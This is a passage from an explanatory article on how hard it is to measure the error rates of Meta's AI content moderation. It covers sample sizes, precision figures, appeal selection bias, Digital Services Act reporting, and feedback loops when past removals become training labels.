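Meta's statement doesn't give the human error rate or any breakdown by category or language, and it doesn't separate wrongful removals from missed violations. The test results in its March announcement cover scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation and stolen accounts, but not hate speech or threats. For solicitation, the systems found twice as much violating content as review teams did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes.

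Even a company of Meta's size would need many examples to show that a model makes 13 percent fewer errors than people in a rare category. If people misjudge 10 percent of threats and a model misjudges 8.7 percent, each would have to judge about 7,900 cases for a standard test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Having both judge the same cases would reduce the number. But someone still has to decide the right answer for each case, and experts may disagree about borderline comments by more than the 1.3 percentage points being measured.

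Meta's published precision is also an average across all its rules. According to *Precision* (2025), Meta estimates this figure by having people review samples of content it has acted on, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. The estimate covers most but not all enforcement.

The choice of denominator affects how serious moderation mistakes seem. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content, but those mistakes made up about one in ten removals. The second figure is more useful to someone whose comment was removed. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that wrongful removals can also rise while precision stays the same, because the company removes more content.

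Averages over time can hide problems too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled wrongful removals for a short period in late 2025. It also announces that AI will help measure the prevalence of violating content. That could make measurement cheaper and more consistent, but if the model that measures hate speech misses the same coded insults as the model that removes it, those insults will stay online and go uncounted.

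### What appeals can and can't reveal

An appeal can restore a comment, but the share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of how often a platform removes comments by mistake. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 comments, 100 of them wrongly. The writers of 30 wrongly removed comments appeal, and so do the writers of 20 rightly removed ones. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, 60 percent will succeed, even though only 10 percent of the removals were wrong. The other 70 harmless comments stay off the site because their writers didn't appeal.

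Appeals against removal also can't reveal harmful comments that a platform failed to remove. In the European Union, people can also complain about content that a platform has left up. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that settle disputes under the Digital Services Act, takes both kinds of case for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Davies (2026) reports that the centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and accused platforms of systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech rules. Because people choose which disputes to bring, these cases can't give the error rate for ordinary comments.

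Whether a person reviews an appeal also matters. In its March announcement, Meta promised that people would keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) describes a woman in Portugal who lost her business accounts that same month. Meta wrongly banned the accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for fraud, and an automated system rejected her appeal. Using the same kind of model for the first decision and the appeal may well repeat the mistake.

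The Oversight Board is an independent panel that reviews some of Meta's decisions. Its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* explains that its cases examine how the automated systems work as well as whether a particular post should stay up. But the board can take only a few emblematic cases, so it is better at finding a faulty rule than at measuring how often the rule leads to wrong decisions.

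The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by language, which can reveal differences that a global average would hide. But a single error rate for automated removals in Portuguese, for example, would still combine spam with threats. And if a platform calculates the rate from decisions it later reversed, the rate will exclude wrongful removals that users never appealed.

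Authorities intervene in very few cases. In a report for Facebook under the Act, Meta (2025) counts 1,965 orders from national authorities about illegal content, including 391 about hateful conduct and 92 about violence and incitement. Nearly all other cases depend on the platform's own decisions and on user complaints.

### When removals become training data

Past moderation decisions can shape future ones. The New York Times archive that Jigsaw used consisted of such decisions. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta trained its language models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals.

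The effect depends on how the platform labels removals that nobody appealed. Suppose it deletes 1,000 comments containing a reclaimed slur, 800 of them harmless. Users appeal a tenth of the harmless removals, and reviewers restore all 80 comments. If the platform treats every other removal as correct, it will label the remaining 920 comments as violations in its new training data. Only 200 of them are, but the next classifier will learn that the slur is a violation 92 percent of the time. It will then remove more harmless comments and produce more wrong labels.

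Training only on the appeals that people reviewed would avoid this loop. It would also correct some of the older system's false alarms, since restored comments provide the harmless examples a classifier lacks. But the training data would lack comments that the old system left up and comments by people who had given up on appealing. The public accounts don't describe how Meta handles these cases or how heavily it weights appeals in training.

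Replacing the reviewers also removes the source of the labels. As slang changes, a platform needs people to label new comments, including both those its models flag and those they classify as harmless. Otherwise, a new kind of threat that the models miss will reach a reviewer only if someone reports it, and without a report the next model will have no labeled examples of it to learn from.
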